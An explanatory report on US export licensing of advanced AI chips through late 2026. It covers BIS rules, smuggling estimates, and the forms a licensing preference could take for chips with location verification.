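# Export licensing preferences for AI chips that carry location verification

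## AI chip exports, licenses and location checks

Under an export licensing preference for AI chips, a government makes it easier to export chips that can verify their location or report their usage once they are abroad. The idea has developed mainly in the United States, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which advanced AI chips can be exported and to which buyers. BIS can examine a sale before the chips ship, but it sees very little afterwards, and smugglers have exploited this.

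### The chips and who sells them

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple multiplications in parallel, which make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games. Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, released its H100 GPU in 2022, and analysts still count other AI chips in H100 equivalents. Data centers install AI chips by the thousand, commonly eight to a server.

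Nvidia designs its chips but has other companies manufacture them, and it often does not sell them directly to end users. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the usual sales routes. Some customers buy from the designer, and others buy finished servers from a builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The rest go through distributors, of which only a few are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics). Distributors seldom deal with end customers, so the last sale is usually made by a reseller, one of many small firms around the world. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that each of these sales gives smugglers an opportunity, and that manufacturing outside the United States makes it harder for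 American law enforcement to notice a diverted chip or intervene.

The United States restricts AI chip exports because the same computing power has civilian and military uses. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS said that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help an adversary develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. (The rule uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the official term.) The main target is China, which BIS places in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also claims jurisdiction over many foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, even if they never enter the United States.

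### The vocabulary of licensing

A license is BIS's permission for a specific export, covering stated items, quantities, parties and uses. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the chip, the destination country and the company receiving it. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters that since 17 November 2023 they have needed a license to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement therefore applies to a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia.

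A license exception, which many other governments call a general license, lets any exporter who meets the published terms ship without a license. BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing in October 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it required exporters to notify the agency about exports of certain chips just below the restricted threshold.

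When no exception applies, officials judge the application under a review policy, which sets a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or a case-by-case review of the facts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or lesser chips to China or Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license for those chips, but their odds of getting one had changed.

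A validated end user is a buyer whom BIS has vetted in advance. BIS opened this status to data centers on 2 October 2024, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country's government must also give security assurances. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that American exporters can supply a data center that qualifies under one general authorization instead of individual licenses. In return, the data center must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, which Avellar and Grunewald point out the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require.

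BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is processing. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. This matches Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), which equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. The November 2026 rule starts to restrict remote access for Chinese companies at 12 million TPP (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), or about 760 H100s by the same arithmetic.

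### One shipment to Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company with no foreign parent is equipping a data center and wants 1,024 Nvidia chips in 128 servers. It orders them from a reseller, which orders them from a distributor. The distributor buys the servers from a builder, which bought the chips from Nvidia. The servers are in a US warehouse.

Until 18 November 2026, this order could ship without a license. A worldwide license requirement had been in the regulations since 2025, but BIS never enforced it. The exporter looked up the servers' export control classification number, screened the buyer and took a statement of who would use the servers and for what. It filed the shipment's details in the government's Automated Export System, which returned a transaction number as proof of filing. It then gave the crates to an air carrier with a commercial invoice and a waybill, and some days later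 the data center logged their arrival.

If the same order is placed on 19 November, the exporter needs a license. It applies to BIS, naming the items, quantities, parties and intended use. Filling in the form takes 29.7 minutes by the official estimate, which BIS repeats in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). But the servers stay in the warehouse while officials consider the buyer, and BIS may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. If BIS approves, the exporter can file, invoice and ship as before, but the parties, quantities and destination on every document must match the license. If the data center belonged to an American company, the exporter could skip the application, provided it sent BIS the required reports.

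Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. A license requirement lets officials review the buyer but doesn't show them where the servers are six months later. The original seller has no general duty to track the chips either. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the law, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for a reseller's conduct only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips. They must ask questions when they see red flags, and they may not deliberately avoid learning about a diversion.

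### Diversion and its scale

Diversion means moving an exported chip to a country or user that its authorization does not cover. Erich Grunewald described the standard method to Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

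In the largest prosecution so far, US prosecutors allege that three men with ties to Super Micro, one of them an executive, steered $2.5 billion of hardware to a front company that was passing the company's servers on to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the conspirators set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspectors' visit.

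In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen said that, according to industry sources, large-scale H100 smuggling had begun by early 2024, and cited journalists who had interviewed participants in eight separate smuggling networks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a claim that was already hard to defend and has since become harder to.

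Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. She does not name the source, but the figure is consistent with the median chip count of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch, a research group, prefers to report H100-equivalents. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines this unit as a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision divided by the H100's, so a newer, faster chip counts for more than one. Epoch's median is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch compares its results with two earlier estimates, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one from a ChinaTalk analyst. The CNAS row covers only 2024, and brackets show each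 model's 90% probability range.

| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch reaches its figure in two ways. On the export side, it lists the cases that prosecutors and journalists have made public, discounts them for allegations that may be false or overstated, and scales up for undetected diversion. The result depends mostly on the assumed detection rate. If 100,000 diverted chips have come to light, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25%, and a million at 10%. Epoch uses 25% as its middle value, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and treats anything from 10% to 80% as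 plausible. The public cases add up to some 282,000 H100-equivalents, but about nine-tenths of that comes from two of them: the Super Micro indictment and press reports on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers appeared to hold roughly 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. No court has yet ruled on most of these allegations.

On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplies the number of gray-market vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000) and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export side. The agreement between these two estimates is encouraging. Agreement among the three rows of the table is weaker evidence, because ChinaTalk built its figure on the CNAS one and Epoch took its vendor method from CNAS. CNAS (2025) itself called some of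 the seller data behind its estimate "patchy and likely unreliable".

Customs records can help check smuggling estimates without assuming how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smuggling would explain the gap of roughly $3 billion, though the records cannot show which chips, if any, the servers contained. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced individual shipments and found only 50 diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all, but warned that such counts almost certainly understate the total. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips is therefore a fair reading of the evidence, but any more exact number depends mostly on an assumption about how many went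 undetected.

These figures exclude chips that stay in a third country while Chinese customers rent them over the internet. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US export controls did not bar this arrangement until November 2026. A check on a chip's location would not reveal such rentals.

### The bargain

In delay-based location verification, a trusted landmark server at a known location sends the chip a timed message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored on the chip. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

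A licensing preference would trade that proof for easier export. A governed chip, meaning one that can prove its location or report its usage after export, would leave the country under lighter terms. An ungoverned chip, one without the function or with the function switched off, would go through ordinary licensing. The Malaysian company would get its servers without the wait, and BIS would have a way to notice if they stopped answering from where they ought to be. (A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location verification a requirement.)

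The value of a license exemption depends on the licensing burden it removes. In October 2026 the Malaysian company needed no license, so an exemption would not have benefited it. An exemption would have had some value a month later, but how much depends on rules that have changed often.

### US chip controls, October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022:** BIS issues its first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China.
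- **25 October 2023:** BIS publishes *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightens those controls and, from 17 November, covers Chinese-headquartered buyers worldwide.
- **2 October 2024:** BIS opens validated end user status to data centers.
- **December 2024:** BIS revises its controls on advanced computing and chipmaking items.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), with worldwide licensing and country caps.
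- **April 2025:** The Commerce Department requires a license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **July 2025:** The United States lifts the H20 restriction; China later restricts imports of the chip.
- **September 2025:** BIS extends its end-user controls to affiliates of listed companies.
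- **November 2025:** BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year.
- **December 2025:** President Trump says he will allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers for 25% of the revenue, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* recounts.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS moves H200-class chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review.
- **31 May 2026:** BIS confirms that the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers applies wherever they are.
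- **9 November 2026:** BIS extends the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027.
- **19 November 2026:** BIS adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, restricts large-scale remote access and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

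## The licensing burden on AI chip exports in late 2026

The rule of 19 November 2026 largely determines which sales a licensing preference could make easier. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, but its terms may change because BIS is still accepting comments. The deadline for comments is 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

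### Who needs a license

Whether a sale needs a license depends on where the chips are going, where the buyer is headquartered and, for data centers, who uses the computing power.

The rule restores an earlier license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS sorts countries into these groups by the kind of risk it sees. D:1 covers national security concerns and includes China, Russia and Vietnam. D:4 covers missile technology and includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. D:5 is the arms-embargo list and also includes China.

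BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees "an unacceptable risk of diversion". The requirement covers transfers inside each country as well, so a Malaysian reseller needs a license to supply a Malaysian data center. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

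These license requirements also apply to chips shipped from factories outside the United States. BIS has jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips through its foreign direct product rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for those chips. Servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia therefore need the same license as servers shipped from an American warehouse.

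Companies with a Chinese parent need a license wherever they are located, but officials have disagreed about how long this has been required. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month enforcement gap, during which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without licenses. BIS confirmed the requirement on 31 May 2026, while Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

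An exporter needs no license for the five added countries if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Whoever exports or transfers chips under this exemption must report to BIS. The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, says the reports are monthly and the first is due on 1 December 2026.

Gayed sees the exclusion as an advantage for American cloud companies over their foreign competitors, and its terms support his view. If a Singaporean and an American company order identical servers for neighboring buildings in the Malaysian state of Johor, only the Singaporean company has to wait for BIS approval. That company would have a reason to ask its supplier for governed chips if they came with a license exemption. The American company already doesn't have to apply, so a preference could offer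 it lighter reporting at most.

The exclusion stops at those five countries, so an American company building in Abu Dhabi still needs a license.

| Buyer | Data center in | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| German company | Germany | No |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | Yes |
| American company | Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report |
| American company | United Arab Emirates | Yes |
| Emirati company | United Arab Emirates | Yes |
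| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Any country outside the United States | Yes |

The table assumes that no license exception applies and that the data center does not supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If it does, a separate control applies, even in Germany.

### Data centers with Chinese customers

Until November, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS nevertheless calls the new control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

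An exporter now needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in D:5 countries or Macau. This applies in every country. If several data centers are networked to share work as one system, their computing power counts together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's computing between them.

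If the Malaysian company's 1,024 chips are H100s, their combined TPP is about 16.2 million, and the company could rent about three-quarters of them to a Chinese customer before reaching the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough to reach it. The threshold therefore allows fewer chips as chips improve.

The control also applies after the sale. If a data center in Japan begins renting above the threshold a year after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license, even if it took no part in the original export. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain one, until 17 February 2027 by Gayed's count. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show their customers.

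Proof of location would do little to relieve this burden because it does not show whether a chip is being rented out. Usage reports from the chip might help, but only if they could be linked to a particular customer.

### The odds of approval and the remaining exceptions

BIS reviews applications under the new data-center control case by case. Its summary of the November rule gives no review policy for the five added countries, so a Malaysian buyer cannot tell from it how likely approval is.

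The odds of approval have varied widely under earlier rules. In October 2023 BIS introduced a presumption of approval for some advanced chips that face foreign competition, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. In January 2026 it introduced case-by-case review for China and Macau, but only for H200-class chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The rule also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Faster chips, including Blackwell, stayed under a presumption of denial.

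A license exception avoids the review, but few exceptions help someone who wants to fill a data center. BIS kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which Morrison Foerster describes as one of the main provisions that survived. It serves companies that send chips abroad for development, production or storage. In April 2024 BIS split the Notified Advanced Computing exception in two, creating Advanced Computing Authorized for chips that needed no notice, according to a release reposted by Public (2024). Both of these exceptions are older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and Gayed does not list either among the deletions, so they have probably survived.

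Gayed's list includes two license exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule: Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which favored companies from close US allies, and Low Processing Performance, a quota exception for small orders. The position of validated end users is less clear, because Gayed writes in one place that BIS removed the whole framework for data centers and in another that it removed the caps on them. If the framework is gone, a foreign data center can no longer get approval in advance, and a preference that depends on validated end user status would need a new legal basis.

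Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor its press release describes any licensing preference for chips with location verification. An American buyer in Malaysia qualifies based on the location of its headquarters and its supplier's reports, whether or not its chips have location verification.

### How long a license takes

President Clinton's 1995 Executive Order 12981 lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review any license application submitted to BIS. BIS has nine days to check an application and refer it to the departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Disputes go to interagency committees. The government is supposed to settle every application, or send it to the president, within 90 days, not counting time officials spend investigating a foreign buyer or waiting for assurances from the buyer's government.

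The usual wait has been well under that limit. BIS handled 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, took an average of 38 days on each, and denied 2%, according to figures Reuters published in August 2025. These figures cover every kind of product BIS licenses, and most applications are less sensitive than one for a thousand AI chips. The denial rate also makes licensing look easier than it is, because BIS returns some applications without a decision and exporters seldom file ones they expect to be denied.

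By the summer of 2025, the licensing backlog was the longest in more than three decades, a US official told Reuters. Other Reuters sources said that BIS had lost experienced staff and nearly stopped working. Nvidia announced in mid-July that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20, but BIS did not begin issuing them until August.

An average of 38 days is therefore a reasonable estimate of the burden in a normal year but probably too low for AI chips in late 2026. The November rule has since added applications from five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, two data-center hubs in Southeast Asia. In 2024, BIS had fewer than 600 employees to handle licensing, rule-writing and enforcement. If it has not hired more licensing officers, applicants can expect longer waits.

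### Approvals for the Gulf states

The largest approvals have depended on negotiations between governments as well as on the ordinary licensing procedure. President Trump announced AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during a visit in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department authorized sales to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, a Blackwell model. The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

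American companies also needed licenses to ship chips to the Gulf. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had licensed it in September to ship Nvidia GB300s to the United Arab Emirates, equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Microsoft said the licenses were based on updated safeguards.

In these cases the government already granted permission to export in exchange for evidence about what would happen to the chips, but it negotiated the terms with each company separately. Under a licensing preference, it would publish the terms in advance, and the chips' location verification would supply part of the evidence. This would help smaller buyers more than G42 or Microsoft, which can negotiate directly with the Commerce Department.

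The six months between the announcement and the approvals are a poor measure of processing time because the two sides were also bargaining over investment and security. A buyer planning a data center still has to wait, whatever the cause. Location verification could shorten the delay only where officials were worried about diversion. It would not help if they were withholding a license to gain something else from the buyer's government.

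### The share of sales that needs a license

Company accounts are a poor guide to how many AI chips go to countries where a license is required. Nvidia booked 18% of its fiscal 2025 revenue in Singapore, but told investors that shipments there made up less than 2%. Many customers pay for their chips in Singapore and install them elsewhere.

The location of existing data centers gives a better, if rough, estimate. In a dataset Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers as of March that year, and China had about 15%. If chip sales followed the same pattern, about three-quarters of the chips would be used in the United States, and at most the remaining quarter could need an export license.

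A licensing preference would have little effect on China's part of that quarter. Some of its chips are Chinese-made, others are smuggled, and the United States withholds its fastest chips from China because of who would use them. Proving that a chip is in Shanghai would not address that concern. This leaves about 10% of computing power in all other countries, including Japan and most of Europe, where ordinary buyers need no license. If half of that 10% were in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and other places where buyers need a license, the relevant share would be 5%, minus whatever American companies own in the five excluded markets.

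That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because Epoch's dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and counts installed machines instead of current sales. Data centers in Malaysia and the Gulf have also grown quickly since March 2025. But even if the figure doubled, a preference aimed at diversion would not affect about nine-tenths of the market. A data center operator in Texas or Frankfurt can normally buy ungoverned chips without a license, so it has no reason to choose governed ones for the exemption.

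The buyers with the most to gain from a licensing preference are non-American companies in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Brazil that have no Chinese parent and few large Chinese customers. Their number grows each time the Secretary of Commerce adds a country to the list, because more buyers then need a license that a preference could exempt them from. If BIS removed Malaysia from the list, data centers there would lose that reason to want governed chips.

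## The forms a licensing preference can take

BIS could favor governed chips in at least six ways, which range from the most generous, no longer controlling them, to the least generous, asking their buyers for fewer reports. None needs a new law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS decide which goods to control and what kinds of authorization to offer. As BIS noted in January 2026, the act also lets it change these rules without first inviting public comment, so it could add or remove a preference quickly.

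The table ranks the six forms by how much of the licensing burden each removes.

| Form | What the exporter submits | Who decides | What it saves | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the control category | The ordinary export filing | The exporter, by classifying the chip | Waiting, risk of refusal, most paperwork | A new rule |
| License exception | The export filing, sometimes with a notice or reports | The exporter, by checking the terms | Waiting, risk of refusal | A new rule |
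| Pre-approval of the buyer | One application about the buyer, then regular reports | A committee of four departments | Waiting and risk on every later shipment | A committee vote |
| Presumption of approval | A full license application | BIS and the reviewing departments | Risk of refusal | A new rule, or a refusal in the single case |
| Faster queue | A full license application | BIS and the reviewing departments | Waiting | An internal instruction |
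| Lighter conditions | A full license application | BIS and the reviewing departments | Paperwork after the sale | Stricter terms in the next license |

The ranking of these forms varies by buyer. A company that will place only one order, for example, gains little from pre-approval and would probably prefer a presumption of approval.

### Exemption from the control category

BIS sorts restricted goods by export control classification number. Category 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain them. If BIS removed governed chips from both categories, exporters could check the classification and then ship them much like ordinary electronics. The Malaysian company could again receive its 128 servers without an official reviewing the order. Bans on supplying weapons programs or blacklisted companies would still apply.

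BIS raised this possibility in an October 2023 rule that tightened the chip controls but, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report, exempted chips for consumer applications. In the same document, BIS asked the public for technical solutions that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train powerful AI models, and so would allow it to exempt other chips in 3A090 and 4A090.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, describes two designs. Under "offline licensing", a chip works fully only while it holds a valid digital permit from its manufacturer or a regulator, so a smuggled chip would eventually become much less useful. Under the "fixed set" design, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a particular group of other chips, so a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into one large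 cluster.

Unlike these two designs, location verification doesn't limit what the chip can do. Ten thousand chips in Johor could train a large model while correctly answering every message from a landmark server. A chip that only proves its location would therefore have been a weak candidate for the exemption BIS had in mind.

No exemption followed. In November 2026, BIS did delete one AI category, 4E091, which covered the learned parameters ("weights") of AI models. According to Gayed, the deletion was part of the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule and was unrelated to security features.

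An exemption would also apply to every destination, because a chip's classification doesn't vary by country. Unless BIS wrote a separate restriction, a governed chip outside 3A090 could go to Shanghai as freely as to Kuala Lumpur. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the fullest case for tying export rules to security features, opposes easier exports to China or Russia even for secure chips, because a determined state might defeat those features.

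BIS can end an exemption by publishing another rule, and exporters may get no warning. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

### License exceptions

Under a license exception, the chip stays in its controlled category, so BIS can limit the preference to certain countries, buyers or quantities. The exporter decides for itself whether a shipment qualifies and risks a penalty if it is wrong. BIS estimates that a submission under a license exception takes five minutes, compared with 29.7 minutes for a license application. For a company buying a thousand chips, not having to wait for an answer matters much more than saving 25 minutes of paperwork.

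An exception can lose much of this value if BIS requires notice of each shipment. Burga writes that Notified Advanced Computing, the 2023 exception that required advance notice, had "proven cumbersome for BIS and industry alike". He proposes that BIS approve a secure chip model once, after which every identical chip would qualify.

The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders was much easier to use. It let a company in most countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Burga proposed reserving most of that allowance for chips with certified security features. BIS has since deleted that exception, and neither Advanced Compute Manufacturing nor Notified Advanced Computing depends on whether a chip can verify its location.

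The best current model for a preference may be the treatment of American companies in Malaysia and the four other added countries. This is technically an exclusion from the license requirement, but the exporter applies the headquarters test itself, as it would under an exception. A preference could keep this structure but test for location verification instead. If the servers could verify their location, the exporter could ship them to a Malaysian buyer without a license and report the results.

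No official would look at the shipment first, so BIS would have to write that test precisely. It would have to specify how often a chip must reply, how accurate the result must be and what happens after a missed reply. Burga lists the difficulty of writing such precise rules among the main reasons BIS rarely ties its controls to security features, especially features that few companies have adopted. He thinks BIS could write an exact standard for delay-based verification but should leave itself more discretion over newer methods.

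### Approving the buyer in advance

Pre-approval means reviewing the customer instead of each shipment. BIS opened validated end user status to data centers in its 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, with the stated purpose of making exports to approved sites "quick and reliable". Pre-approval saves more applications when a customer buys repeatedly. A data center that buys its chips in ten batches avoids ten license applications, while one that buys everything at once replaces one application with another that may be longer.

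Either the data center or its supplier can apply. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists the information the applicant must provide, including every name the data center uses, and BIS can ask for more. It may also ask for details of the data center's customers, security safeguards and compliance procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024).

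The End-User Review Committee then votes. Commerce chairs the committee, which also has members from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve a buyer but only a majority to remove one. BIS announced some removals, along with tighter chip controls, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

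According to BIS, a refusal creates no new license requirement, and the applicant can still apply for ordinary licenses. The data center version covers exports and reexports but not transfers within a country, a gap that has mattered more since November. A Malaysian reseller, for example, could not use it to supply a data center in Malaysia from local stock.

#### The national authorization of January 2025

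The AI Diffusion Rule split the data center program into two statuses. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could become universal validated end users, which let them build data centers almost anywhere under one authorization. Other companies could become national validated end users, with authorization for specified locations. Companies from arms-embargoed countries could not get either status, and neither status covered building in those countries.

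BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required both kinds of applicant to have a credible plan for meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a record of having met them. According to Burga, applicants for national validated end user status also had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the intended destination country, and BIS named delay-based location verification as one possible method. He called this the most concrete case of BIS making easier exports conditional on the ability to verify location.

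The preference for governed chips was still only indirect. BIS placed the duty on the data center operator, which did not need chips with location verification if it could satisfy officials in another way. But an operator planning a site with tens of thousands of chips would have had a good reason to ask Nvidia for the function, since counting servers by hand is slow.

The national authorization shows that officials were willing to write location verification into an export rule. But within four months of publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned whether operators would have asked for the feature or whether manufacturers would have changed their chips in response.

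#### What remains of the two programs

The national and universal authorizations almost certainly no longer exist. They were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS says the November 2026 rule formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule. The location condition would have ended with them.

The original data center program predates the 2025 additions, so BIS could have repealed them without touching it. The guidelines for data center authorizations were still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, in July 2026. Gayed's descriptions of the change conflict, so it is unclear whether the program survived. It seems more likely that it did, because undoing the 2025 amendments would bring back the 2024 text. If it did, BIS could restore a location condition by amending the guidelines, without creating a new kind of authorization.

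### Better odds in exchange for evidence

A more favorable review policy can make approval more likely, but the exporter must still file a full application and wait for a decision. In its January 2026 rule on chips for China, BIS made such a policy depend on evidence. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The B200, at about 36,000 TPP, is well over the TPP limit.

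For these chips, BIS replaces its presumption of denial with case-by-case review if the exporter makes nine certifications. If any are missing, the presumption of denial applies, although an exporter can apply without the certificate if it promises to deliver it before shipping.

Several of the certifications protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take factory capacity away from them. It must also show that the total computing power of a given product sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what American customers have received for use in the United States. If those customers have received 600,000 H200s by the time of the application, China and Macau can receive no more than 300,000.

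An independent laboratory must then confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample it selects from a batch, and it checks the chips' computing power, memory and connections against the figures in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason. Exporters that rely on that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they tell BIS they have chosen another.

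None of the nine certifications requires proof of a chip's location after export. The closest one requires a description of the physical security at the buyer's site, which might make theft harder but would not reveal whether the buyer had moved the chips. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, but that list shows who will use the chips over the internet, not where the chips are. The laboratory finishes its work before the chips leave the United States.

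The omission is curious because BIS treats the same chip very differently depending on its location. An H200 going from the United States to a Chinese company in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, but one going to the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. The presumption also applies if someone reexports the chip to China from another country. A periodic location check would help BIS notice if a buyer moved chips from Shanghai to Malaysia after getting a license, but the rule relies on the buyer's paperwork and whatever checks BIS chooses to make.

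The rule is nevertheless a useful template. BIS could require a laboratory to confirm that a governed chip's verification function works and resists tampering. It could also return exporters to ordinary review if the laboratory lost its approval. Someone would also have to keep checking the chips abroad.

BIS expected the January change to bring about 100 more license applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. The reasoning behind this forecast is sound, since many exporters will accept extra paperwork for a better chance of approval. A presumption of approval, which BIS tied in October 2023 to the destination and the location of the buyer's headquarters, would improve that chance further. Officials could still refuse a suspicious buyer, which they could not do in advance under a license exception.

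### Faster queues and lighter conditions

A faster queue would only save the exporter time. The exporter would send the same application to the same officials, who would look at chips with location verification first. The AI chip rules contain no clear precedent for this. The closest is the set of deadlines in President Clinton's executive order, which gives the reviewing departments 30 days. Officials could agree to answer within ten days for chips that can verify their location.

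This would save about four weeks compared with the 38-day average of 2023. It could save much more during a backlog like that of 2025, but the same officials would then have less time for other applications, so applicants whose chips lack location verification would wait longer. Designing a chip around the promise would also be risky, because BIS could drop it through an internal instruction, and exporters might find out only when their applications slowed down.

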